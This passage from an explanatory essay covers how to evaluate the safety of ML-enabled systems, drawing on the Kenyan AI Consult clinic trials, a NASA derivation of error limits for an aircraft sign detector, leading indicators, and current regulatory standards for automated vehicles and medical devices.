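Two problems each account for a large part of the drop from 95% to about a third. Participants often left out important symptoms, so the models named a relevant condition in only about two thirds to three quarters of the conversations. Even when the models did name one, many participants left it out of their final answer. The models tended to list several possibilities, some of them wrong, and participants had trouble telling which to believe.

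When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, the results were better than with real people and predicted real people's results poorly. Developers who test their chatbots on simulated patients could therefore overestimate the chatbots' value.

All three chatbots date from 2024, so the percentages don't describe current ones. But more medical knowledge could not have closed the gap, since the models alone already identified conditions correctly in 95% of cases. To close it, a newer chatbot would have to ask about missing symptoms or end with advice that people can follow. Current chatbots may well do both, and repeating the trial with them could measure how much that helps.

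A second objection is that the patients were invented. A participant who reads about a sudden, severe headache isn't in pain or frightened, and may put less effort into the conversation than someone who is. The direction of this bias is unclear, because frightened people may also describe their symptoms badly. But with invented cases, researchers know the right answer and can include emergencies without putting anyone at risk.

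### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses a language model to check the officer's notes during the visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for a moderate concern and red for a serious one. The officer has to acknowledge a red alert but can ignore the advice.

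*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits in early 2025. Penda had given the tool to a random half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. Doctors who didn't know which clinicians had the tool then rated the notes from 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

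Patients' own reports were less clear. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those treated with AI support said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. The difference could be due to chance, and Penda reached only about 39% of patients.

The tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, but the number of patients not feeling better differed by only about 5 per 1,000 between the groups. The published figures imply that reviewers saw a treatment error in more than half of visits without the tool, yet nearly all patients who answered the phone felt better. Most errors in primary care evidently don't stop a patient from recovering within eight days, though some may do harm later.

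The error count also has weaknesses. The doctors rated only the notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones, so some of the improvement may be in the writing rather than the care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance on whether it contained an error. Ratings by language models showed a larger benefit (19% to 22% fewer treatment errors) than the doctors' ratings did. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because the tool also used a language model to check the notes. OpenAI, which makes the tool's model, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

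Patients' behaviour can also be a misleading proxy. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had wanted the medicines. Inappropriate prescriptions would therefore have scored better on a metric that counted seeking care elsewhere as a failure.

Two deaths during the study show the difference between a model and a system. In both cases, the model produced red alerts that might have helped if the clinician had followed them. One clinician was in the group without the tool, where the model ran but its alerts weren't shown. The other had the tool, but in the first month, when red alerts didn't always appear on the screen. A test of the model alone would have counted both cases as successes.

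### The larger Kenyan trial

A second trial with outside researchers started four days after the first study ended. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. Their main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, having a diagnosis missed, and dying. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14 without knowing their group, and lost contact with only about 1% of them.

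| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Deaths or hospital admissions | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with the tool. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 45% lower to 8% higher). Neither figure is evidence of a real difference, but the change of direction shows that confounding can remain after randomisation when few units are randomised. The trial randomised 103 clinicians rather than the 9,347 patients, and the clinicians worked at different clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At another, 90 saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without it. If failures are more common at some clinics, such imbalances can reverse the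 raw comparison.

As in the first study, the notes were better. Reviewers were more likely to find the diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. They also judged 92% of a sample of 1,000 red alerts to be mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and about 4% to be unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%.

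The trial may have underestimated the tool's effect. During the first study, clinicians with AI Consult learned to make fewer mistakes before any alert appeared, and some of them may have been in the control group of the second. Penda also coached clinicians to act on red alerts in the first study but added no such incentives in the second. If coaching matters, the two studies tested different systems, even though the tool was much the same.

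Agweyu and colleagues had planned for a large effect, a fall in failures from 2% to 1%. They would have needed roughly 40,000 patients to reliably detect a reduction of about a quarter. They cite an estimate that detecting modest changes in deaths and hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients. They conclude that a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

Individual stories can't settle the question either. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer in Nairobi credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect. "That child would have just gone home," she says. The story is good evidence that the tool can help, but to know how often it does, researchers also have to count the children for whom it made no difference or made things worse.

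### Cost, delay and models that change

The cost of a trial depends heavily on how much of the work routine care already covers, though developers often object that trials cost too much and take too long. In MASAI, the women were already coming for screening, the image archive randomly assigned them to groups, and a cancer registry helped to identify the cancers. Penda's first study used routine phone calls, which were cheap but reached fewer than half of the patients. Research assistants in the second trial reached almost everyone, but they enrolled only about 110 patients a day in a network with more than 1,000 daily visits. At that pace, enrolling 40,000 patients would take about a year.

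Some delay is unavoidable, because an interval cancer can take two years to appear. In the Kenyan trial, most of the delay came after the data were collected. PATH (2025), a health organisation, announced the trial in March 2025, and enrolment took 12 weeks, from April to July. Agweyu and colleagues submitted their paper in December, and the journal published it the following June. Korom and colleagues released their results three months after their study ended. Trial researchers could also release their results this early, while reviewers check the paper.

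GPT-4o, the model behind AI Consult, was well out of date by the time the second trial appeared. Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot in time and expect newer models to do better. Penda can switch AI Consult to another model without rebuilding it, so a trial of one model may be obsolete before it ends. This is a good reason to design trials differently, but trials are still needed because a newer model's better benchmark score doesn't show that patients do better.

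An organisation that can't install a tool everywhere at once can stage the roll-out, drawing lots to decide which clinics get the tool first and using the clinics still waiting as the comparison. Every clinic gets the tool in the end, which makes the plan easier to accept. More clinics have the tool in later months, so researchers must compare clinics within the same month. Otherwise the season becomes a confounder, as in a before-and-after study.

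Another option is to let the developer update the tool during the trial while a randomly chosen control group continues without it. Suppose a network replaces version 1 with version 2 halfway through, and these are the rates of treatment failure:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| First half (version 1) | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Second half (version 2) | 1.2% | 1.6% |

Comparing the groups within each half shows that version 1 had no effect and version 2 prevented a quarter of failures. Looking only at the patients with the tool would overstate the effect of the update. Their failure rate halved, but failures also fell by a third without the tool, perhaps because the rainy season ended.

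The drawback is that the patients are split between versions. If a trial needs 40,000 patients to detect a reduction of this size, and the developer updates the tool four times, no single version will have enough. Researchers can pool the versions to measure the effect of having the tool and keeping it up to date, which is closer to what a clinic buys. To check whether an update made the tool worse, they can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases, as Larsen and colleagues did. If the results differ in ways that could matter to patients, they can then randomly assign clinicians to one version or the other.

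## Designing a safety metric for one task

A trial can measure only the harms its designers chose to count, so they have to choose a metric before they choose a study. The National Academies conclude that general performance metrics are not usually enough to evaluate safety, and that researchers need metrics for specific variables, operating scenarios and tasks. They also found little published guidance on evaluating an ML-enabled system once it is in operation. Engineers therefore have to design most of these metrics themselves, using tools from older branches of safety engineering.

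### The steps in order

In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025), at NASA's Ames Research Center, works through part of the design of a safety metric for an aircraft with a forward-facing camera. While the pilots taxi, a neural network checks the camera's images for no-entry signs, and the system warns the pilots when they approach a restricted area.

| Step | Question | Answer for the sign alert |
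|---|---|---|
| Hazard | What could cause harm? | The aircraft passes a no-entry sign and enters a prohibited area |
| Operational variable | Which quantity in the world should fall? | Entries into prohibited areas |
| Exposure | How much opportunity is there for harm? | Taxi operations and signs passed |
| Comparator | What is the alternative? | Crews who taxi without the alert |
| Confounders | What else differs, and how will the study deal with it? | Airport, visibility and crew experience; turn the alert on for randomly chosen flights |
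| Acceptable rate | How often may the function fail? | Once per 1,000 flight hours |
| Share for the learned component | How much of that may the model use up? | 2 missed signs in 10,000 |
| Required score | What must the model achieve in tests? | Miss the sign in at most 10% of images |
| Run-time safeguards | What catches the model's errors? | A rule that combines 12 images, and the pilots' own eyes |
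| Monitoring | What could show that the design no longer holds? | Missed signs, false alerts and taxiing above 30 knots |

Pai derives the required score from the acceptable rate and the component's share, both taken from an earlier study of the same system. Specifying a comparator, confounders and monitoring is one way to complete the design.

The first step is to identify the hazard, because it determines which errors matter. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, give the example of a model that reads traffic lights. Reading red as green is dangerous, while reading green as red mainly causes delay, so a single error rate for both would be a poor safety requirement. To find hazards, they recommend that a team of experts go through the system's functions with guide words such as "no", "too much"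 and "too little". For the sign alert, this would give deviations such as "no warning" and "too many warnings".

Engineers should choose the comparator and list the confounders before they collect data, because they can't adjust for visibility if nobody recorded it. The evaluation contract and the RAVE checklist cover much of this for driverless cars. If random assignment is impossible, engineers can compare flights at the same airport in similar weather, although crews that choose to use the alert may still be more careful than crews that don't.

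### From a limit on missed signs to a score per image

The acceptable rate depends on how severe the failure would be. The pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so a faulty alert counts as a minor failure. American aviation guidance allows one minor failure per 1,000 flight hours, which is 4 faulty alerts per 1,000 flights if the average flight lasts four hours.

Engineers divide such a limit among the parts of a system with a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure. In this example, the learned component's share is 4 missed alerts in 10,000 flights, a tenth of the total. An average flight encounters two no-entry signs, which halves the limit to 2 in 10,000. Pai states this limit as the chance of missing a sign in one taxi operation.

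The aircraft's speed determines how many images the system can use. At the maximum taxiing speed of 30 knots, the aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's assumed reaction time of three seconds, and then needs 20 metres to stop. The camera has to detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. That leaves 19 metres, or about 1.2 seconds, in which the system analyses 12 images.

Pai's rule confirms a sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of the 12 images. The system therefore misses the sign only if the network misses it in 7 or more. If the network misses it in 10% of images, and the misses are independent, the chance of this is a binomial sum:

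chance of missing the sign = sum for i = 7 to 12 of C(12, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(12 − i)

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. The first term is 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵, or about 4.7 in 100,000, and the other five add only 0.3. The total is about 5 in 100,000, a quarter of the limit. The limit would be reached at a miss rate of 12.4% per image, so a requirement of 10% leaves some margin.

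Under these assumptions, the whole component finds 99.995% of signs with a recall of only 90%, which might look mediocre on a benchmark. But the result depends heavily on the calculation. The earlier study of this system allowed a miss rate of 19% per image with a rule of 5 detections in 12. That system would miss 4 signs in 10,000 by the binomial sum, twice the limit.

A lower threshold also makes false alerts more likely, for example when a poster that resembles a no-entry sign stays in view for several images. Pai's derivation covers only taxi operations with a real sign and assumes that nothing else in view looks like one. Pai acknowledges that the requirements are too optimistic because they don't account for false detections.

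The test must also be large enough to measure the score accurately. Pai requires the measured miss rate to be within 1.2 percentage points of the true rate, with at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of a larger error. A standard inequality then gives a minimum of 26,393 independent samples.

### When the misses come in clusters

The binomial sum assumes that errors on the 12 images are independent, but the camera takes the images within about a second, so they show the same sign in the same light. If glare hides the sign in one image, it probably hides it in the next.

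Pai recognises that the images are not independent, but argues that assuming independence is acceptable because the assumption is used only to set the requirements. The requirements meet the limit by construction, and engineers must then verify the system against all of them with realistic, correlated images. Pai adds that random errors lie between the best case, a network that is always right, and the worst case, a network that is always wrong.

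This defence works if engineers really do test how often the system misses a whole sign, which is one of Pai's requirements. The requirement for single images is not enough, because a network can meet it and still exceed the limit many times over. Suppose that 1% of signs are hard to see, perhaps because of faded paint, and the network misses them in 90% of images. It does slightly better than required on the rest, so its average recall is still 90%. In 10,000 signs:

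| | Signs | Images in which the network misses the sign | Signs missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary signs | 9,900 | 9.2% | 0.3 |
| Hard signs | 100 | 90% | 99.9 |
| All signs | 10,000 | 10% | about 100 |

Although the network has exactly the recall that Pai requires, the system misses about 1% of signs, which is fifty times the limit. Detecting every ordinary sign would raise the network's recall to 99.1%, but the system would still miss almost every hard sign. The system could stay within the limit while meeting the 10% requirement only if no more than about 1.5 signs in 10,000 were hard.

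Burton suggests limiting more than the average error rate, for instance with a maximum number of errors in a row or a requirement that errors be spread evenly across types of input. For the sign alert, a useful test report would state:

- the share of whole signs that the system missed, and the number of separate signs and approaches in the test
- how the misses were distributed, including how many approaches had 7 or more
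- separate results for conditions such as glare, snow and faded paint, with an estimate of how common each is at the airports where the system will operate
- whether any of the test signs also appeared in the training data
- the number of false alerts per taxi operation

Engineers can use the estimates of how common each condition is to correct for a test set with too many or too few hard signs. Burton's acceptance criterion does this by weighting each input by its probability in use. Because these probabilities are estimates, the report should also show how the result changes under other plausible mixes of conditions.

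Engineers can test the limit directly in this case. If the system missed none of 15,000 signs in independent approaches, they could be 95% confident that its miss rate was below 2 in 10,000. The approaches would have to cover many airports, because 15,000 passes by the same 50 signs would provide little evidence about signs elsewhere. A system with a true miss rate of 5 in 100,000 would still have about an even chance of missing at least one sign, so the engineers should plan for a larger test. For a catastrophic failure with a limit of one in a billion, the same method would need 3 billion trials. Engineers then have to calculate the risk from tests of the parts. An unjustified assumption of independence is most dangerous in that calculation, because no direct test can expose it.

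### Counting what the pilots catch

The acceptable rate for the alert assumes that the pilots are also watching. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that safety tests should measure such pairs of people and AI together. The paper criticises a benchmark of laboratory safety whose makers judged current models unsafe because none identified more than 70% of hazards. If a researcher overlooks 20% of hazards and an AI overlooks 30%, the two together overlook only

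0.20 × 0.30 = 6%

provided that their errors are independent and the researcher acts on the AI's warnings. On those terms, a model that fails the benchmark would prevent 70% of the researcher's oversights. Radpour is right that a pass mark for the model alone can't show whether it would be useful as a second check. But the 6% is only a projection, and it has the same weakness as Pai's binomial sum.

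Faded signs are hard for pilots too. Suppose pilots overlook 1% of all signs, and half of the signs they overlook are hard ones that the camera also misses. Out of 10,000 signs, the pilots overlook 100 without the alert and about 50 with it. Multiplying the two miss rates, 1% each, would give only 1 overlooked sign. The alert is still worth having in this example, but it halves the number of overlooked signs rather than reducing it by 99%.

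A more informative metric for a warning system is therefore the share of hazards that a person would miss without the warning but handle safely with it. Engineers could estimate this share in a flight simulator by giving the same scenes to crews with and without the alert. They should also record how often crews ignore the alert, because false alarms, which Radpour treats mainly as a nuisance, can erode pilots' trust in correct alarms.

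### Leading indicators

Entries into prohibited areas are rare, so a safety team needs leading indicators, which are proxies that give an earlier warning. Common examples are near misses, hard braking and violations of the assumptions behind a safety argument.

The sign alert shows why assumptions are worth tracking. Pai assumes a top speed of 30 knots. At 35 knots, the aircraft needs about 81 of its 85 metres for the pilot's reaction and braking. That leaves about 0.2 seconds, enough for two images at the same rate, so the system can't collect six detections in time, however good the network is. If flights begin to encounter four signs each instead of two, the limit for each sign falls to 1 in 10,000. An airline could notice both changes in its ordinary flight data before an aircraft enters a prohibited area.

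Before relying on an indicator, analysts need to check that it predicts harm. For example, they can test whether, across many streets, those with more near misses per mile later have more injuries per mile. They have to adjust for traffic and road type, because busy junctions may have more of both. The evidence is stronger if a change that reduces near misses, such as a new speed limit, also reduces injuries. Analysts should then repeat the check on data they didn't use to choose the indicator.

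An indicator that works for human drivers may fail for automated ones. The two rates are related by:

crashes per mile = hard-braking events per mile × crashes per hard-braking event

Suppose human drivers brake hard 1,000 times per million miles and have one crash per 250 of these events, while a driverless taxi brakes hard 2,000 times per million miles and has one crash per 1,000. The taxi brakes hard twice as often but has 2 crashes per million miles, compared with 4 for human drivers. People often brake hard because they noticed something late, whereas the taxi may brake hard as a precaution. A software update can also change the number of crashes per hard-braking event, so analysts need to measure it again after a major change.

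Companies can also improve an indicator without making anyone safer:

| Indicator | How a company could game it | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Near misses | Narrow the definition, or count only people whom the car's own sensors detected | Review random video, or use roadside cameras |
| Hard braking | Program the car to brake just below the threshold, even when it should brake harder | Ask for the full range of braking forces, together with collisions |
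| Violated assumptions | Write assumptions so loose that nothing violates them, or leave some unmonitored | Fix the list before launch and audit the records |

The near-miss count has the most serious weakness. If a car passes a cyclist too closely without ever detecting them, its log contains no near miss, so a car with worse detection can have a better record. Monitoring for conditions outside the operational design domain has the same problem. The National Academies point out that models often fail to recognise such conditions, which makes it almost impossible to define a meaningful safety metric for the model itself. At least one indicator should therefore come from a source independent of the model.

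GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, describes draft United Nations guidance with reporting templates and thresholds for "critical occurrences" in automated driving. Shared thresholds would stop each company from choosing its own definition. Companies could still try to stay just below the thresholds, so regulators would also need to see events that don't reach them.

### What to fix before anything changes

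A company should write down the rules for judging an update before it sees the results. Otherwise, it can choose a comparison that favours the update. The rules should apply even to updates that look minor, since small changes to training data, model settings or the environment can have very large effects on a system's behaviour, as the National Academies warn.

For software, the rules should specify which stored cases every new version must pass and set separate requirements for dangerous cases. An update to the sign detector might raise average recall from 90% to 95% but make one sign in 1,000 almost undetectable. The system would then miss at least 10 signs in 10,000, which is five times the limit.

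The company also needs a rule for stopping a release. Suppose its fleet normally has two injury crashes a week, and it will withdraw an update if there are six or more in the first week. It would withdraw a harmless update only about 2% of the time, but it would catch an update that doubled the crash rate only about 21% of the time. If a leading indicator normally occurs 200 times a week, random variation is about 14 events in either direction, so a 25% rise, or 50 events, would stand out. This is the main reason to validate such indicators before the update. Releasing the update first to a randomly chosen part of the fleet would also limit the damage and provide a fair comparison.

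The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to notify the approval authority of changes to the sensors or their installation, which the authority then reassesses. Manufacturers must also give the software a new identification when a change alters a regulated function. Every crash and near-miss record should include that identification so that analysts can tell the versions apart.

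When a company extends the operational design domain, it should at first report results from the new conditions separately. Suppose the sign alert misses 1 sign in 10,000 at its original airports and 1 in 100 at new, snowy ones. If the new airports account for 1% of all signs, the combined rate is just under the limit of 2 in 10,000, but the rate at the new airports is fifty times the limit. The company should decide beforehand how many miles, flights or patients it needs in the new setting before it combines the results.

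The baseline can change too. Suppose a regulator requires automated cars to have no more than half the crash rate of human drivers. If human drivers have 4 crashes per million miles, an automated car with 1.8 passes. If better emergency braking lowers the human rate to 3, the same car fails, although it is no more dangerous than before. A regulator might want this, since the alternative to the automated car has become safer, but it should say so in advance. Adding a fixed maximum crash rate would keep the standard from loosening if human driving gets worse.

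Sometimes the system changes the comparator. If driverless taxis take over most easy trips, human drivers are left with the hard ones, and their average crash rate rises without anyone driving worse. Pilots who have used the sign alert for years may watch less closely when it is off, so testing them with and without it would overstate how much it helps pilots who have never had it. Researchers should measure performance without the system before its launch, and keep a comparison group afterwards if they can.

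### What regulators accept now

Someone still has to choose the acceptable rate. Dong and colleagues describe several principles that regulators use:

- In Britain, companies have to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, considering the cost and effort of reducing it further.
- French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones.
- Under a third principle, a new technology must not significantly increase the risk to the group of people with the lowest natural death rate.

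The principles can lead to different decisions. A driverless train that is as safe as existing trains would satisfy the French rule, but British regulators could still require a cheap improvement that prevents deaths.

Current rules for ML-enabled systems also vary in how they define acceptable performance:

| Rules or guidance | What counts as acceptable | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| European aviation guidance | A failure probability that depends on severity | For the system's failures, but no general limit for a model's score |
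| UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products | A convincing argument that the product is acceptably safe | None |
| British law on self-driving vehicles | At least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, with safer roads overall | None |
| UN rules on automated driving | No unreasonable risk, and at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver | None |
| US clearance of medical devices | Substantially equivalent to a device already on the market | Depends on the device |

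Aviation has the clearest numerical safety objectives but no settled way to apply them to a model. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance proposes connecting a system's safety objectives to the metrics of its learned components. Pai criticises the guidance for not explaining how to derive a model's requirements from such an objective, which metrics to choose or what values to accept. The NASA example is an attempt to answer these questions, and Pai calls it an initial method.

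UL 4600 calls for a safety case and for indicators that would show if the safety case's claims were wrong, but it sets no maximum crash rate. This suits products as different as a delivery robot and a lorry. However, developers propose the acceptable risk themselves, so two products that follow the standard can differ greatly in safety.

In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two aims, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads must be safer with them than without them. A vehicle could meet the second aim without meeting the first. If average drivers had 4 injury crashes per million miles and careful and competent ones had 1.5, a vehicle with 2 would make roads safer when it replaced average drivers, but it would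 be less safe than the careful and competent ones.

Nobody can measure the crash rate of careful drivers directly, so the government's draft principles describe how a careful driver behaves. The British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) lists the five themes as vehicle control, anticipating and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, interacting with other road users, and adapting to road conditions. It is reasonable to test these behaviours before authorisation, but they are proxies, so regulators should check after launch that vehicles which do better on them also injure fewer people. The consultation on the draft closed in September 2026, and the final version is due to go to Parliament in 2027.

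A UN forum approved similar rules for automated driving in June 2026. Mondaq's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that they require an audited safety management system and a safety case supported by simulation, track tests and real driving, but set no fixed performance metrics. They also prohibit AI that modifies itself. Countries such as the United States, China and Canada must each decide whether to adopt the rules. A separate binding regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale, including those of the European Union, is not yet in force. According to a notice from the United Nations (2026), it will count as adopted in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

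The UN rules leave much of the choice of comparator to the manufacturer. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* describes a proposal under which manufacturers could model a reference driver, define good driving behaviour or combine such approaches, and none is presumed better. They would have to explain their choice and process any data on human drivers appropriately. This flexibility makes sense while the methods are new, but "as safe as a careful driver" may then mean different things for two cars. An authority could make the claims comparable by asking every manufacturer to also report results against one common group of drivers.

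Under its standard of substantial equivalence, the FDA compares a new medical device with an older one. This lets useful devices reach patients without a large trial, but it doesn't show whether either device improves patients' health. For example, the agency's clearance summary for the sepsis alert gives no results on deaths.

The FDA also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Once the agency has authorised the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application, which encourages them to set their tests and pass marks in advance. The method for measuring performance in use is less settled, and in 2025 the agency asked for public comment on how to do this for AI-enabled devices. For the sepsis alert, a good evaluation would include deaths among all emergency patients and a comparison group without the alert.
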